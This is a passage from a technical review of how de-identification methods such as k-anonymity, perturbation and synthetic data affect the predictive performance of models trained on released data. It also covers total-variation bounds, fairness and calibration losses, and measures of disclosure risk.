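The relative change in P, the chosen performance measure, can look small even when the release has destroyed much of what the model could learn. Suppose always guessing the most common outcome is 75% accurate, a model trained on the original data is 83% accurate, and one trained on the release is 79% accurate. The relative change is only −5%, but the model trained on the release has half the original model's advantage over guessing (4 percentage points instead of 8). *k-Anonymity in Practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues, 2021) therefore plots its results between two baselines, with the accuracy of the original-data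 model as the upper one and the accuracy of guessing the most common outcome as the lower one.

When the release also contains columns that the holder left unchanged, a model trained without the quasi-identifiers is a useful third baseline. If it predicts as well as the model trained on the full release, the generalised ages and districts contributed nothing to the prediction, and the holder could have removed them.

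The test set consists of people whose records were left out of training, and its size limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. The smallest dataset that Slijepčević and colleagues used has 830 records, and they kept 30% of them, or 249, for testing. An accuracy of about 80% on 249 people has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Testing both models on the same people makes the estimate of the difference between them somewhat more precise, but a loss of one or two points could still be due to chance.

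### Testing on original or de-identified records

The test records can be original or de-identified, and so can the training records. Each combination answers a different question.

| Trained on | Tested on original records | Tested on de-identified records |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | The baseline | What happens when an ordinary model receives coarser or noisier inputs |
| Release | How the model would do on people with full records | How the model would do on people whose records have had the same treatment |

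In the swapped table from the previous section, the readmission rates of 25% in N and 75% in S are spurious. A model trained on that table using only the district will predict readmission for patients from S and no readmission for patients from N. It is right about six of the eight patients in the swapped rows but only four in the original rows, which is no better than chance. Testing on the swapped rows overstates the model's accuracy because those rows contain the same false pattern the model learned.

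A test on de-identified records can also make a model look worse than it is. If the hospital adds noise to the ages in the test rows, even a model that has learned the true relationship will put some patients on the wrong side of a threshold. The score then combines the loss from training on worse data with the loss from predicting from it.

The right test depends on where the model will be used. A clinic that runs the model on its own patients knows their exact ages and districts, so it needs a test on held-out original records. De-identified test records suit an outside analyst who will only ever receive files de-identified in the same way. Most clinical prediction resembles the clinic's case, but a recipient who has only the released data cannot test on original records, so the data holder has to run that test or keep some original records for it.

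k-anonymity adds a practical difficulty, because it is a property of groups and new patients arrive one at a time. A 40-year-old fits none of the age bands in Release A. If the holder generalises with a fixed rule, such as "under 40" and "40 or over", the clinic can apply the rule to anyone. Some algorithms instead use local generalisation, which can treat the same value differently in different records, so there is no single rule to pass on. Slijepčević and colleagues replaced each numeric band with its mean, a format in which a model could also take an exact age.

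They nevertheless tested on anonymised rows, as did Iyengar and *Towards a Data Privacy-Predictive Performance Trade-off*, whose results appear below. All three studies transformed the data before separating the training and test rows, so the test rows could influence how the training rows were grouped, whereas future patients' records cannot. Their figures are weaker evidence about models that will be used on full records than about models that will be used on de-identified ones.

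### Building the task into the transformation

The experiments so far described take the release as given. A holder who knows the task can instead choose the transformation to suit it. Iyengar's classification metric was an early attempt to do so. It charges a penalty of 1 for every suppressed row and for every row whose outcome differs from the majority outcome in its equivalence class, then averages over all N rows:

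CM = (1/N) Σ penalty(r)

If nothing is suppressed, CM is the error rate, on the same rows, of a model that predicts the majority outcome in each class. In Release A, the two classes from district N each contain a single outcome and add no errors, while the two from district S each contain one minority row, so CM is 2/8, or 0.25. In Release B, each class of four has one minority row, so CM is again 0.25. The two releases are equally good for this purpose, although Release B's range penalty is ten times as large. Deleting both columns would raise CM to 0.5.

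Iyengar extended the idea with a cost matrix, which can penalize some mistakes, such as missing a readmission, more than others. Iyengar also extended it to numeric outcomes, where the penalty is the spread of the outcome's values within each class as a share of their spread in the whole table.

Iyengar tested the metric on 30,162 records from the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from the US census. The task was to use eight attributes, all treated as quasi-identifiers, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, searched for good generalisations at values of k from 10 to 500. One set of runs minimised CM, and another minimised the general loss metric described in the previous section. Iyengar then trained a decision tree on each result.

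The tree's error was 17.1% on the original data and between 17.3% and 18.5% on the releases that minimised CM, even at k = 500. About a quarter of the people in the file were high earners, so predicting that nobody was would give an error of about 25%. The CM releases therefore kept at least four fifths of the tree's advantage over that guess. The error was much higher on the releases that minimised general loss, and at k = 200 and above the tree misclassified every high earner.

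The release for k = 250 suggests why the targeted approach worked. The algorithm completely erased work class, occupation, race, gender and native country, so the release could not be used to study occupations, for example. It kept only two age bands (split at 39), three levels of education and three kinds of marital status. These crude categories were enough for this prediction, but the general loss of the targeted releases was very high, averaging around 0.8 per column.

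These error rates are somewhat optimistic, because the algorithm used the incomes of all 30,162 people to choose the generalisations, including the people later used for testing in cross-validation. Iyengar partly checked this by applying the chosen generalisations to another 15,060 records. CM got worse, mainly because more of the new rows fell into classes that were too small and had to be removed.

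LeFevre, DeWitt and Ramakrishnan took a similar approach in 2006, which they called workload-aware anonymisation. They started from Mondrian, an algorithm that begins with the whole table as one class and keeps cutting it in two as long as each part has at least k records. Ordinary Mondrian cuts the attribute with the widest range of values at its median. A variant called InfoGain Mondrian makes the cut that leaves the outcomes least mixed, measured by the average entropy of the outcome in the resulting parts, weighted by size.

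At k = 4, the eight patients can be split only once. A cut by age produces Release B. A cut by district puts the four patients from N in one class and the four from S in the other. The district cut has the lower range penalty, 0.36 against 0.72, because it keeps one column intact and the age bands are only moderately wider. But half the patients in each district were readmitted, so this cut leaves the full 1 bit of entropy and a model could learn nothing about readmission from it. The age cut reduces the entropy to 0.81 bits, so InfoGain Mondrian would choose it.

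Both methods try to put people with the same outcome in the same class. When the outcome is also sensitive, as readmission is, this creates the condition for the homogeneity attack. The class 42–48, N has a perfect score on Iyengar's metric, but it is also the class from which the neighbour learned the patient's outcome. Iyengar recognised the problem and concluded that sensitive attributes cannot be targets for this kind of optimisation. Entropy l-diversity conflicts directly with InfoGain Mondrian because it sets a minimum for the entropy of the outcome within each class, which InfoGain Mondrian tries to reduce.

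Later algorithms improved on these, but the evidence for them is often narrow. Slijepčević and colleagues describe one based on mutual information that outperformed InfoGain Mondrian with several classifiers on a single dataset, again Adult. They also complain that studies of new algorithms are hard to compare because the methods vary and few researchers publish their code or choice of quasi-identifiers.

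### k-anonymity and four classifiers

Slijepčević and colleagues tried to fill this gap by comparing general-purpose algorithms, which know nothing about the task. They used four datasets:

- Adult, with 45,222 records, to predict high income
- California housing, with 20,640 records, to predict how close an area is to the ocean
- An Indonesian survey of 1,473 women, to predict their choice of contraception
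- Mammography results for 830 patients, to predict whether a lesion was malignant

They anonymised each dataset with Mondrian and three other algorithms at values of k from 2 to 100. Two of the other three group similar records together. The third, Optimal Lattice Anonymization (OLA), applies the same level of generalisation to a whole column and searches for the combination of levels that loses the least information. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They kept only the quasi-identifiers and the outcome so that the models could not use other columns to make predictions. This makes the experiment a strict test of how much information remains in the altered columns.

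On Adult, the F-score hardly changed up to k = 100 with any algorithm except OLA. On the housing data, Mondrian's results declined moderately until k = 79 and then dropped by up to 17%. The mammography results stayed fairly stable at first under most algorithms, but from k = 59 onwards they fell by 18% to 58% under Mondrian and OLA, depending on the classifier. Some of these models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

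Dataset size probably explains much of this pattern. At k = 100, the Adult file can contain at most 452 equivalence classes. The mammography file can contain at most 14 at k = 59 and eight at k = 100, so its five predictors can take only a few distinct combinations of values. The same k therefore constrains a small file much more than a large one, even though the 1/k bound on linkage is identical.

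Utility also does not fall smoothly as k rises. With OLA it fluctuated, because a small change in k can make the algorithm choose a quite different combination of generalisation levels for the columns. On Adult, XGBoost with OLA fell to the level of guessing at k = 85. A holder who tests a release at k = 50 therefore has little reason to assume that a model would perform about as well at k = 55. The results also depended on which information loss metric OLA minimised. A metric based on generalisation levels worked best for three of the classifiers, while average class size worked better for nearest neighbours. Slijepčević and colleagues decline to recommend any one metric.

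In a few cases, performance improved as k increased. On the housing data, the nearest-neighbour classifier improved up to k = 20 under the two grouping algorithms. Slijepčević and colleagues treat such cases as outliers and suggest that the generalised categories happened to correspond to the outcome, which made classification easier.

Tree-based learners generally performed best. The linear support vector machine failed completely on the anonymised housing data, perhaps because it cannot use coarsened longitude and latitude as well as trees can. The researchers kept every learner's settings fixed, including ten neighbours for the nearest-neighbour classifier, and suspect this explains some of that classifier's poor results. A recipient would normally tune the settings to the released data, so part of the measured loss may be avoidable.

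### Stronger protection, perturbation and newer methods

*Towards a Data Privacy-Predictive Performance Trade-off* (2022) reports much larger losses. The researchers made 1,074 transformed variants of 62 datasets, using five techniques alone and in combination. They treated every attribute as a quasi-identifier and chose the settings that gave the lowest risk of record linkage. They then trained five learners on 80% of each variant and tested them on the remaining 20%.

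For the variants with the lowest linkage risk, the median change in F-score was close to −100% for almost all learners, so a typical model identified almost no positive cases correctly. This figure covers only the 18 of the 62 datasets to which the researchers could apply all five techniques. Models trained on some more lightly transformed variants performed as well as those trained on the original data. The result is good evidence that minimizing linkage risk across every column can make a dataset useless for prediction, but it doesn't show how much de-identification usually reduces performance.

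*Protecting Data through 'Perturbation' Techniques* (Wilson and Rosen, 2003) examined how noise and other perturbation affect classification, but most later work judged perturbed data by simple statistics. *Impact of Data Perturbation for Statistical Disclosure Control on the Predictive Performance* (Johnson and Mostafa, 2025) compares ten machine learning algorithms on data altered by two perturbation methods. General additive data perturbation draws replacement values from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, to preserve means, variances and correlations. The other method adds a copula, which describes the dependence between columns separately from each column's distribution, and so suits columns that do not follow a bell curve.

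Johnson and Mostafa used one real dataset and simulated data from three models. Simulation lets the researcher know the true relationship and vary it. A method that preserves correlations should serve a linear model well, but it may erase patterns that only a more flexible learner would find. Among the eight patients, for example, age predicts readmission in district N but not in district S. No correlation between two columns captures this difference, so a release could preserve every correlation and still lose it. Because the same perturbed file can be useful for one learner and not for another, Johnson and Mostafa look for learners that are robust to perturbation instead of reporting a single overall loss in predictive performance.

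Recent results on health data are more encouraging. In *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*, Wei, Benson and Capan (2025) predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 119,871 patients from two US hospitals. They compared a standard k-anonymity algorithm with two methods that use mathematical optimisation. The best method changed precision and recall by only 2% relative to the original data and protected patients better than k-anonymity.

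That method comes from *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (Wei, Benson and colleagues, 2025). It enforces k-anonymity while minimising information loss and maximising the variety of sensitive values in each class. The conflict Iyengar faced does not arise here because the sepsis study treats past illnesses as sensitive but the sepsis code, the outcome, as non-sensitive, though patients might not agree with this classification.

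The proper baseline for the 2% figure is a model that never sees the quasi-identifiers. These are only six of the dataset's 106 variables: age, gender, race, ethnicity, length of stay and number of visits. If past illnesses and diagnoses carry most of the information about sepsis, even very destructive treatment of those six would have little effect.

Studies of other new methods mainly compare them with one another. *Differentially-Private Data Synthetisation for Efficient Re-Identification Risk Control* (Carvalho, Moniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method gives better predictive performance than synthetic data from generative networks and from existing differentially private methods, with a competitive level of risk. This comparison is useful to someone who has already decided to release synthetic data, but it doesn't show how much predictive performance the recipient loses compared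 with the original data. In education, *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining* tests a framework on five datasets with tasks such as predicting student outcomes, on the grounds that little was known about how anonymisation affects such tasks.

### Why the reported costs differ

| Work | Predictors altered | Protection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar | All eight | k from 10 to 500, fitted to the task | Error of 17.3% to 18.5%, against 17.1% |
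| Slijepčević and colleagues | All | k from 2 to 100, not fitted to the task | Almost no loss on Adult; 18% to 58% on mammography from k = 59 |
| *Towards a Data Privacy-Predictive Performance Trade-off* | All | Lowest linkage risk | Median F-score change near −100% for almost all learners |
| Wei, Benson and Capan | Six of 106 variables are quasi-identifiers | Best of three methods | 2% change in precision and recall |

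The apparent conflict between these results probably comes mainly from how much of the predictive information the researchers altered. They left a hundred variables unchanged in the sepsis data but exempted none in the 62-dataset experiment. A data holder can make either result more likely through the choice of quasi-identifiers, which also determines which attackers the privacy claim covers. A holder who declares few quasi-identifiers keeps performance high partly by assuming that attackers know little.

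The Adult results show that altering every predictor does not always greatly reduce predictive performance. Adult is an easy case because the file is large and a few coarse facts about age, education and marriage predict income almost as well as the full record. Because researchers have used it so often, the literature may understate how much k-anonymity reduces performance on smaller files or subtler tasks.

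The measured loss from the same failure depends heavily on the performance measure. When Iyengar's tree misclassified every high earner, its accuracy fell from about 83% to about 75%, a relative drop of 9%, while its F-score for high earners fell to 0, a drop of 100%. The choice of measure alone could explain part of the gap between the alarming and the reassuring results, particularly on datasets with a rare outcome.

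The effect of anonymisation also depends on the learner. Wei, Benson and Capan cite studies of health data in which some models' performance was stable or even improved after anonymisation, while others got clearly worse. Reporting only the average across learners, or only the best result, hides these differences, and the recipient needs to know how much performance drops for the one learner they will use.

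### What a good result certifies

Suppose a hospital trains a random forest on its released data to predict readmission, and on held-out original records it scores within one percentage point of the model trained on the original data. In the terms of the first section, the object of this certificate is the release together with the training procedure. The property is the one-point difference, and the use covered is predicting readmission with that learner for patients like those in the test set.

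Each prediction task needs its own test. Iyengar's release for k = 250 was nearly as good as the original data for predicting income, but it contained no information about occupation. Linear models also need a separate test, because they can perform badly on a release that works well for trees, as they did on the housing data. A data holder who expects many uses could test a range of tasks and learners, but these would still be only a sample, chosen by the holder, of what recipients might do.

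Performance results apply to the population tested, which is easy to overlook because most experiments draw the training and test rows from the same file. Wei, Benson and Capan, for example, matched patients with and without sepsis to obtain a more balanced dataset. This is a reasonable way to compare releases, but precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A model that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients has a precision of 89% when half the patients have the condition, but only 30% when 5% have it.

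An overall score can also hide a large loss for a small group. If recall falls from 80% to 40% among patients who make up 5% of cases, and stays the same for everyone else, overall recall falls by only two points. Patients with unusual records are often the most likely to be affected, because de-identification alters their records most. Wei, Benson and Capan found that older adults, frequently hospitalised patients and racial minorities were especially vulnerable to privacy attacks, and that removing vulnerable patients from the data made the models less accurate. A data holder can check for such losses by measuring performance separately for each group, provided the test set contains enough of its members.

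## Whether low information loss guarantees a good model

Low information loss does not guarantee a good model, though a data holder who cannot test every use of a release may rely on it. If the release has nearly the same distribution as the original data, a model trained on it will predict nearly as well, under fairly mild conditions. But a low score does not establish that the distributions are similar, because the usual measures compare only parts of them and a model may depend on the rest. High information loss does not necessarily produce a bad model either.

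### An outcome that depends on two features together

Suppose a large file has two independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. The outcome is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. A model that uses both features can predict the outcome perfectly. The data holder then shuffles the second feature's values across the records.

Before the shuffle, only four of the eight combinations of features and outcome occur, each in a quarter of the records. Afterwards all eight occur, each in about an eighth. The shuffle doesn't change the distribution of any column. The joint distribution of each pair of columns also stays the same, apart from small chance differences, because any two columns are independent both before and after. But the features together no longer help predict the outcome, so the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to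 50%.

Most of the measures described earlier would not detect this change. All correlations are 0 in both files, and the Hellinger distance is 0 for every one-column and two-column table. pMSE is also 0 if the propensity model includes only single columns and pairs. Adding the three-way interaction raises it to 0.083, a third of its maximum. A distance between individual values would detect the shuffle, since about half the values in the column change, but the score would be the same if the column were unrelated to the outcome.

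Checking larger tables can still miss relationships that involve more columns than the tables contain. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes a fidelity score that averages the differences over tables of one to five columns. If the outcome is 1 whenever an odd number of five such features equal 1, shuffling one feature leaves every table of up to five columns unchanged but again makes the outcome unpredictable.

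Real outcomes are rarely this extreme, because features that matter in combination usually carry some signal alone. Releases still lose structure that column-by-column checks cannot detect. Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, studied the weekly study times of four year groups of Japanese pupils and synthetic versions generated from summary statistics. For each week, they linked pupils with similar study habits and counted the resulting groups. This count varied 2.6 to 4.9 times less over the term in the synthetic data than in the real data. They then shuffled each column within each week. The real data always differed clearly from their shuffled copies, but three of the four synthetic versions did not differ clearly from theirs.

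### Equal accuracy from unequal releases

Conversely, greater information loss did not worsen classification in the eight-patient example. Release B has twice the discernibility score of Release A and ten times its range penalty, but Iyengar's classification metric is 0.25 for both. A model that predicts the majority outcome in each equivalence class therefore gets 6 of the 8 patients right under either release.

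These figures come from the same rows that supplied the majorities, so they are only an illustration. The original table would score 8 out of 8, but only because each patient is alone in a class. The releases tie because both separate patients under 40 from those over 40, which is enough for this rule. Release B also loses the districts and the finer age bands, and the information loss measures count that loss whether or not a prediction depends on the missing detail.

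### The total variation bound

Closeness does guarantee performance if it covers whole records, including the outcome. Let p(z) be the probability of a complete record z in the original distribution P, and q(z) its probability in the release's distribution Q. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

This is the simple distance used for t-closeness, applied to entire records instead of one sensitive column. It runs from 0 to 1. For any fixed model f whose loss on each record lies between 0 and M, the expected losses L under the two distributions satisfy

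|L_P(f) − L_Q(f)| ≤ M · TV(P, Q)

The difference in expected loss is the sum of loss(z) × (p(z) − q(z)) over all records. The positive values of p − q add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV, so the sum lies between −M · TV and M · TV. For the error rate, M is 1, so a TV of 0.01 can change a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Swapping the districts of the 37-year-old and the 42-year-old reaches this limit. For district and readmission, the total variation between the original and swapped tables is 0.25. The accuracy of the rule that predicts readmission only in district S also differs by 0.25, because the rule is right for six patients in one table and four in the other.

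A trained model needs one more step, because the release also influences which model the learner chooses. Let f_P be the best model for the original distribution and f_Q the best for the release, both from the same family of models. Then

L_P(f_Q) ≤ L_Q(f_Q) + M · TV ≤ L_Q(f_P) + M · TV ≤ L_P(f_P) + 2M · TV

The middle step holds because f_Q is the best model for the release. With a total variation of 0.01, training on the release lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. This assumes that the learner comes close to the best model in its family, which requires enough records. The loss must also be bounded. Squared error in predicting hospital costs has no upper limit, so a few badly distorted records could change the average error by any amount.

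*Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) separates the distribution of the features from their relationship to the outcome. Its worst-case bound for yes/no outcomes holds for every family of classifiers. The bound adds twice the total variation distance between the real and synthetic feature distributions to a term for errors in the outcome probabilities.

They also prove that closeness is not necessary. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 80% when a feature is positive and 20% when it is negative. In a version of their example, the feature is positive for 90% of real people but only 10% of synthetic people. The total variation distance between the two feature distributions is 0.8, yet the best rule is the same in both files and misclassifies about 20% of people in each. More generally, the distribution of the features does not matter if the learner's model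 family includes the best possible classifier and every outcome probability in the release is on the same side of one half as in the real data. This result ignores sampling error. In practice, a release with very few records of some kind gives the learner little evidence for predicting their outcomes.

### Estimating total variation in wide tables

The bound has limited practical use because nobody can reliably measure total variation between wide tables without strong assumptions about the data. Twenty yes/no columns allow about a million possible records. If two samples of 10,000 records come from a distribution in which all of these are equally likely, only about 1% of the records in one sample will have a match in the other. The total variation calculated from the samples will be about 0.99, although the true value is 0. The number of records needed for a reliable estimate grows almost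 as fast as the number of possible records, so each extra yes/no column nearly doubles the number needed.

Even with only two columns, the estimated total variation can be large if the columns have many categories. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (Wang, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) compares the shares of New York taxi trips between each pair of city zones, using a similarity score equal to 1 minus the total variation. Two samples of real trips scored only 0.73, so the estimated total variation was 0.27 without any de-identification.

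Easier calculations give only a lower limit on total variation (TV), but the bound needs an upper limit. Total variation calculated on a few columns can never exceed the total variation between complete records, but it can be much smaller, as the exclusive-or example shows. Training a classifier to tell the two files apart also gives only a lower limit. If the files are the same size, the best possible classifier would label a share (1 + TV)/2 of the rows correctly, so a classifier that labels 60% of new rows correctly is evidence that total variation is at least 0.2. A classifier that does no better than guessing proves little, because a better one might succeed.

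The total variation between the two files cannot exceed the share of rows changed, so the holder has a useful upper limit when the method leaves most rows unchanged. If only 2% of the rows change, the limit is 0.02. The swap changed two of the eight rows, which gives the limit of 0.25. Generalisation and synthesis usually change so much of the file that the limit is too high to be useful.

### Studies of closeness and model performance

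Without a usable bound, the case for generic measures depends on whether releases with good scores tend to produce good models. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022) provide the most favourable evidence in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*. They applied three synthetic data generators to 30 health datasets, making 20 synthetic versions each time. They ranked the generators by six measures of how close the synthetic data was to the real data, including pMSE and a Hellinger distance for all columns together. They compared these rankings with the difference in logistic regression performance between the synthetic and real data. One performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one.

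All six measures ranked the generators better than chance, and the Hellinger distance did best. Converting the test statistics for AUROC to average rank correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, gives 0.63 for the Hellinger distance, 0.50 for pMSE and 0.40 for the weakest measure. The measures are therefore useful for choosing a generator, but their rankings could still be well off for any one dataset.

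The test was also lenient, because an ordinary logistic regression adds up the separate effects of the features and so could not have used an exclusive-or pattern even in the original data. El Emam and colleagues also appear to have tested the synthetic-data models on synthetic records, which can hide false patterns. Because they averaged over 20 versions, their results describe the generators rather than the single version a hospital would normally release. *Should we synthesize more than we need*, a study of medical data, chose its fidelity measure based on a comparison with the same findings, but it also tested predictions on real records.

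In *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI*, Hansen, van der Schaar and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite result with a harder test. They trained XGBoost, which can use interactions between features, on synthetic versions of 11 datasets and tested it on real records. They measured fidelity as a rescaled KL divergence, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Generator | Fidelity | AUROC on real records |
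|---|---|---|
| None (real data) | 1.0 | 0.866 |
| Bayesian network | 0.998 | 0.622 |
| CTGAN | 0.979 | 0.797 |
| Normalising flow | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| TVAE | 0.966 | 0.792 |
| TabDDPM | 0.846 | 0.813 |

Of the five generators, the one with the best fidelity produced the worst model, and the one with the worst fidelity produced the best. The rank correlation between fidelity and model performance was −0.7. Five averages are enough to show that a nearly perfect fidelity score can accompany a poor model, but too few to show that higher fidelity harms performance, and TabDDPM's fidelity was very uncertain. This mismatch could easily occur with a score that compares one column at a time. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) cites this work for the general claim that statistical fidelity is a poor predictor of performance, which is too broad given El Emam and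 colleagues' results. Column-by-column distances also closely tracked performance in simulations by Xu and colleagues, though the simulated outcome depended only on the sum of four features.

The results on taxi data were also mixed. Wang and colleagues trained models on synthetic trips to predict fares. Models trained on trips from the generator with the smallest earth mover's distance from the real trips, 0.43, explained only 54% of the variation in fares on average, with large differences between runs. Models trained on trips from a generator with a distance of 1.03 explained 88%. The best generator for predicting fares, TabDDPM, had a distance of 0.44 and its models explained 95%, so a small distance occurred with both very good and poor predictions.

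The best-known evidence on noise is Fletcher and Islam's *Measuring pattern retention in anonymized data* (2015). They extracted decision-tree rules from each original dataset, randomly changed up to 30% of the feature values, and measured how well the rules still held. This measure correlated only weakly with the accuracy of models trained on the noisy data, with absolute correlations from 0.04 to 0.36. However, retention of specific rules is not a standard information loss measure, and the correlations appear to pool datasets in which accuracy falls at different rates, which can hide agreement between rule retention and accuracy within each dataset. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can be accurate even when the original patterns have changed than that generic information loss measures are useless.

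More recent work suggests that agreement among metrics depends on the kind of damage. *OmniSynth* (2026) tested utility metrics on health data with controlled faults. All of them responded when noise affected every variable, but they diverged in some other scenarios. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) found that the ranking of metrics for synthetic images changed with the mix of benchmarks. A measure of appearance correlated with model performance at only 0.23 and a measure of geometry at 0.53, but a score that combined them reached 0.83. A data holder who validates a generic measure on one kind of data and alteration therefore has limited grounds for trusting it on another.

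### Rare cases and small groups

Even a very small total variation (TV) between two files allows serious damage to a small group. If the group makes up a share g of both files, a fixed model's error rate within it can differ between the files by as much as TV/g. With a TV of 0.01 and a group share of 2%, the difference can reach 50 percentage points.

Suppression can cause this kind of damage. Suppose four patients in a file of 10,000 share an unusual combination of quasi-identifiers, and the holder requires 5-anonymity. Deleting all four changes the distribution by a total variation of only 0.0004, but a model can no longer learn anything specific about such patients. Generalisation keeps their rows but groups them with others. If all four returned to hospital and the holder merges them with 96 patients whose readmission rate is 25%, the merged class has a rate of 28%. A model that predicts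 the majority outcome for that class would miss all four readmissions.

Noise can overwhelm a rare pattern in the same way. One of Fletcher and Islam's rules for the Adult data matched fewer than 1,000 of 30,162 people. Most of this group had large capital gains, and 95% of the group were high earners. After random changes to 30% of the values, about 4,000 records matched the rule, and 32% of those belonged to high earners. The number of records matching another rule fell from over 8,000 to about 3,000, with almost no change in their mix of incomes. A small group is more vulnerable because even a small fraction of the other records can outnumber its original members when noise moves them into the group.

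*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) measured how k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness affect model predictions for demographic groups. It used Adult and two other datasets and treated every attribute except the outcome as a quasi-identifier. On Adult, the gap between men and women in the share of actual high earners that the model identified rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8 at k = 100. The gap in the share predicted to be high earners rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68. Differences by race grew only slightly. The abstract reports increases of up to four orders of magnitude, but a gap can grow that much only if it was almost zero to begin with.

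A likely reason is that coarse categories erase the details that distinguish high-earning women from other women, so the model relies on the group average. At k = 10, raising the permitted share of deleted rows from 10% to 50% narrowed the gaps in some cases and widened them in others.

Fairness scores that measure whether similar people receive similar predictions improved under stronger anonymisation. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against reading much into this. Generalisation makes people's records identical, so the model has to treat them alike, and deleting every feature would produce a perfect score for the same reason.

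### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 25% of the patients it gives a 25% risk return to hospital. Accuracy can stay the same while these risks become much less informative. Release A gives the two younger patients from district N a risk of 0%, the two older ones 100%, and everyone in district S 50%. Release B gives all younger patients 25% and all older patients 75%, which is right on average for each age group but wrong for each district within it. Both releases predict six outcomes correctly, but the mean squared difference between risk and outcome is 0.125 for Release A and 0.19 for Release B.

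The difference matters if the hospital calls every patient whose risk exceeds 20%. It would call six patients using Release A, including all four who were readmitted, but all eight using Release B.

Xu and colleagues' result, which concerns whether a predicted probability falls on the correct side of one half, therefore gives no protection here. A release that changes a true risk of 95% to 55% leaves the yes/no prediction intact, but a doctor deciding which patients need help most would be working from badly wrong numbers.

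### Tasks unknown at the time of release

Total variation between complete records covers every task, because any column could serve as the outcome. A measure the data holder can calculate in practice covers less. According to *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), utility has no universal definition, and the same data can be very useful for one task and much less useful for another. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, TabDDPM was best for classification, CTGAN for choosing between learning algorithms and TVAE for identifying important features. TabDDPM also did best at predicting taxi fares, but on a second taxi dataset it scored 0.11 for trips between zones, compared with 0.73 for two real samples.

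Better measurement cannot settle conflicts between users' needs. SDC Practice gives the example of one analyst who needs detailed geography and another who needs detailed ages. The holder can release only one version safely, so someone has to decide which analyst gets less detail than they need.

One alternative is to let researchers explore a synthetic version and then send their code to the holder, who runs it on the original data. Inoue and Yasutake describe a pilot of this arrangement on an educational data platform. Across 25 requests from four researchers, running the code on the original data confirmed an average of 36% of the findings from synthetic data, and synthetic datasets with similar fidelity scores had markedly different confirmation rates. This check catches false findings but not patterns that the synthetic version has lost, because researchers who never see a pattern have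 no reason to test for it.

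## Disclosure risk: how the exposure of individuals is measured

Disclosure risk describes what an attacker can do with a release, whereas information loss and predictive utility describe its usefulness to a recipient. A risk figure therefore means little without a description of the attacker. The same release would give different chances of success to a neighbour who knows that someone was in hospital, a company with a population register and an engineer who can rerun the software behind a synthetic file.

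### Sample and population uniqueness

A record is sample-unique if no other record in the file has the same quasi-identifiers. It is population-unique if nobody else in the population has them. All eight patients in the original table are sample-unique, because no two share both age and district. This exposes them to a neighbour who knows they were in hospital. An attacker without that knowledge cannot be sure of a match, because other 42-year-olds may live in district N. *Microdata* therefore treats sample uniqueness as the relevant quantity when an intruder may know who took part.

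In *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, Skinner and Elliot compare three measures for a file that is a sample from a population of N people. For each combination j of quasi-identifier values, F_j is the number of people in the population who have it, and f_j is the number in the sample. I(·) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

- Share of the population that is unique: Pr(PU) = Σ I(F_j = 1) / N
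- Share of sample-unique records that are population-unique: Pr(PU|SU) = Σ I(f_j = 1, F_j = 1) / Σ I(f_j = 1)
- Probability that a unique match is correct: θ = Σ I(f_j = 1) / Σ F_j · I(f_j = 1)

Suppose a sample has three unique records, and their combinations belong to one, two and five people in the population. Pr(PU|SU) is 1/3, because only the first record is population-unique. The other two are also at risk, because an attacker who finds a matching person will be right half the time for one and a fifth of the time for the other. Eight people in the population match one of the three records, and three of these matches are correct, so θ is 3/8.

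Each measure suits a different attacker. θ applies to an attacker who searches the population at random until a person matches exactly one record in the file. An attacker who first picks a unique record and then looks for a matching person would succeed with probability (1 + 1/2 + 1/5)/3, or 57%. The same three records have a risk of 33%, 38% or 57%, depending on the measure. Skinner and Elliot consider the attacker behind θ more plausible because that attacker uses the whole file.

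θ is also easier to estimate than population uniqueness, for which Skinner and Elliot found no reliable method for small samples. For θ they derive a simple formula:

θ̂ = πn₁ / (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂)

Here π is the share of the population in the sample, n₁ is the number of combinations that occur once in the sample, and n₂ is the number that occur twice (pairs). Many pairs imply that many records unique in the sample share their combination with someone outside it. A 10% sample with 1,000 unique records and 200 pairs has an estimated θ of 22%. Test results for 1991 census records of about 450,000 people in Great Britain agreed well with the theory.

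θ is one number for a whole file. Elamir and Skinner, in *Record-level Measures of Disclosure Risk for Survey Microdata*, estimate the same probability for each record separately, which again requires a statistical model.

### Record linkage

The 1/k bound on linkage, which is 1/2 for Release A and 1/4 for Release B, applies to an attacker who knows that a person is in the release. An attacker who does not know who was in hospital is less likely to be right. If 20 residents of district N are aged 42 to 48 and two of them are in Release A, an attacker who picks one of the 20 at random and links that person to one of the two rows has a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

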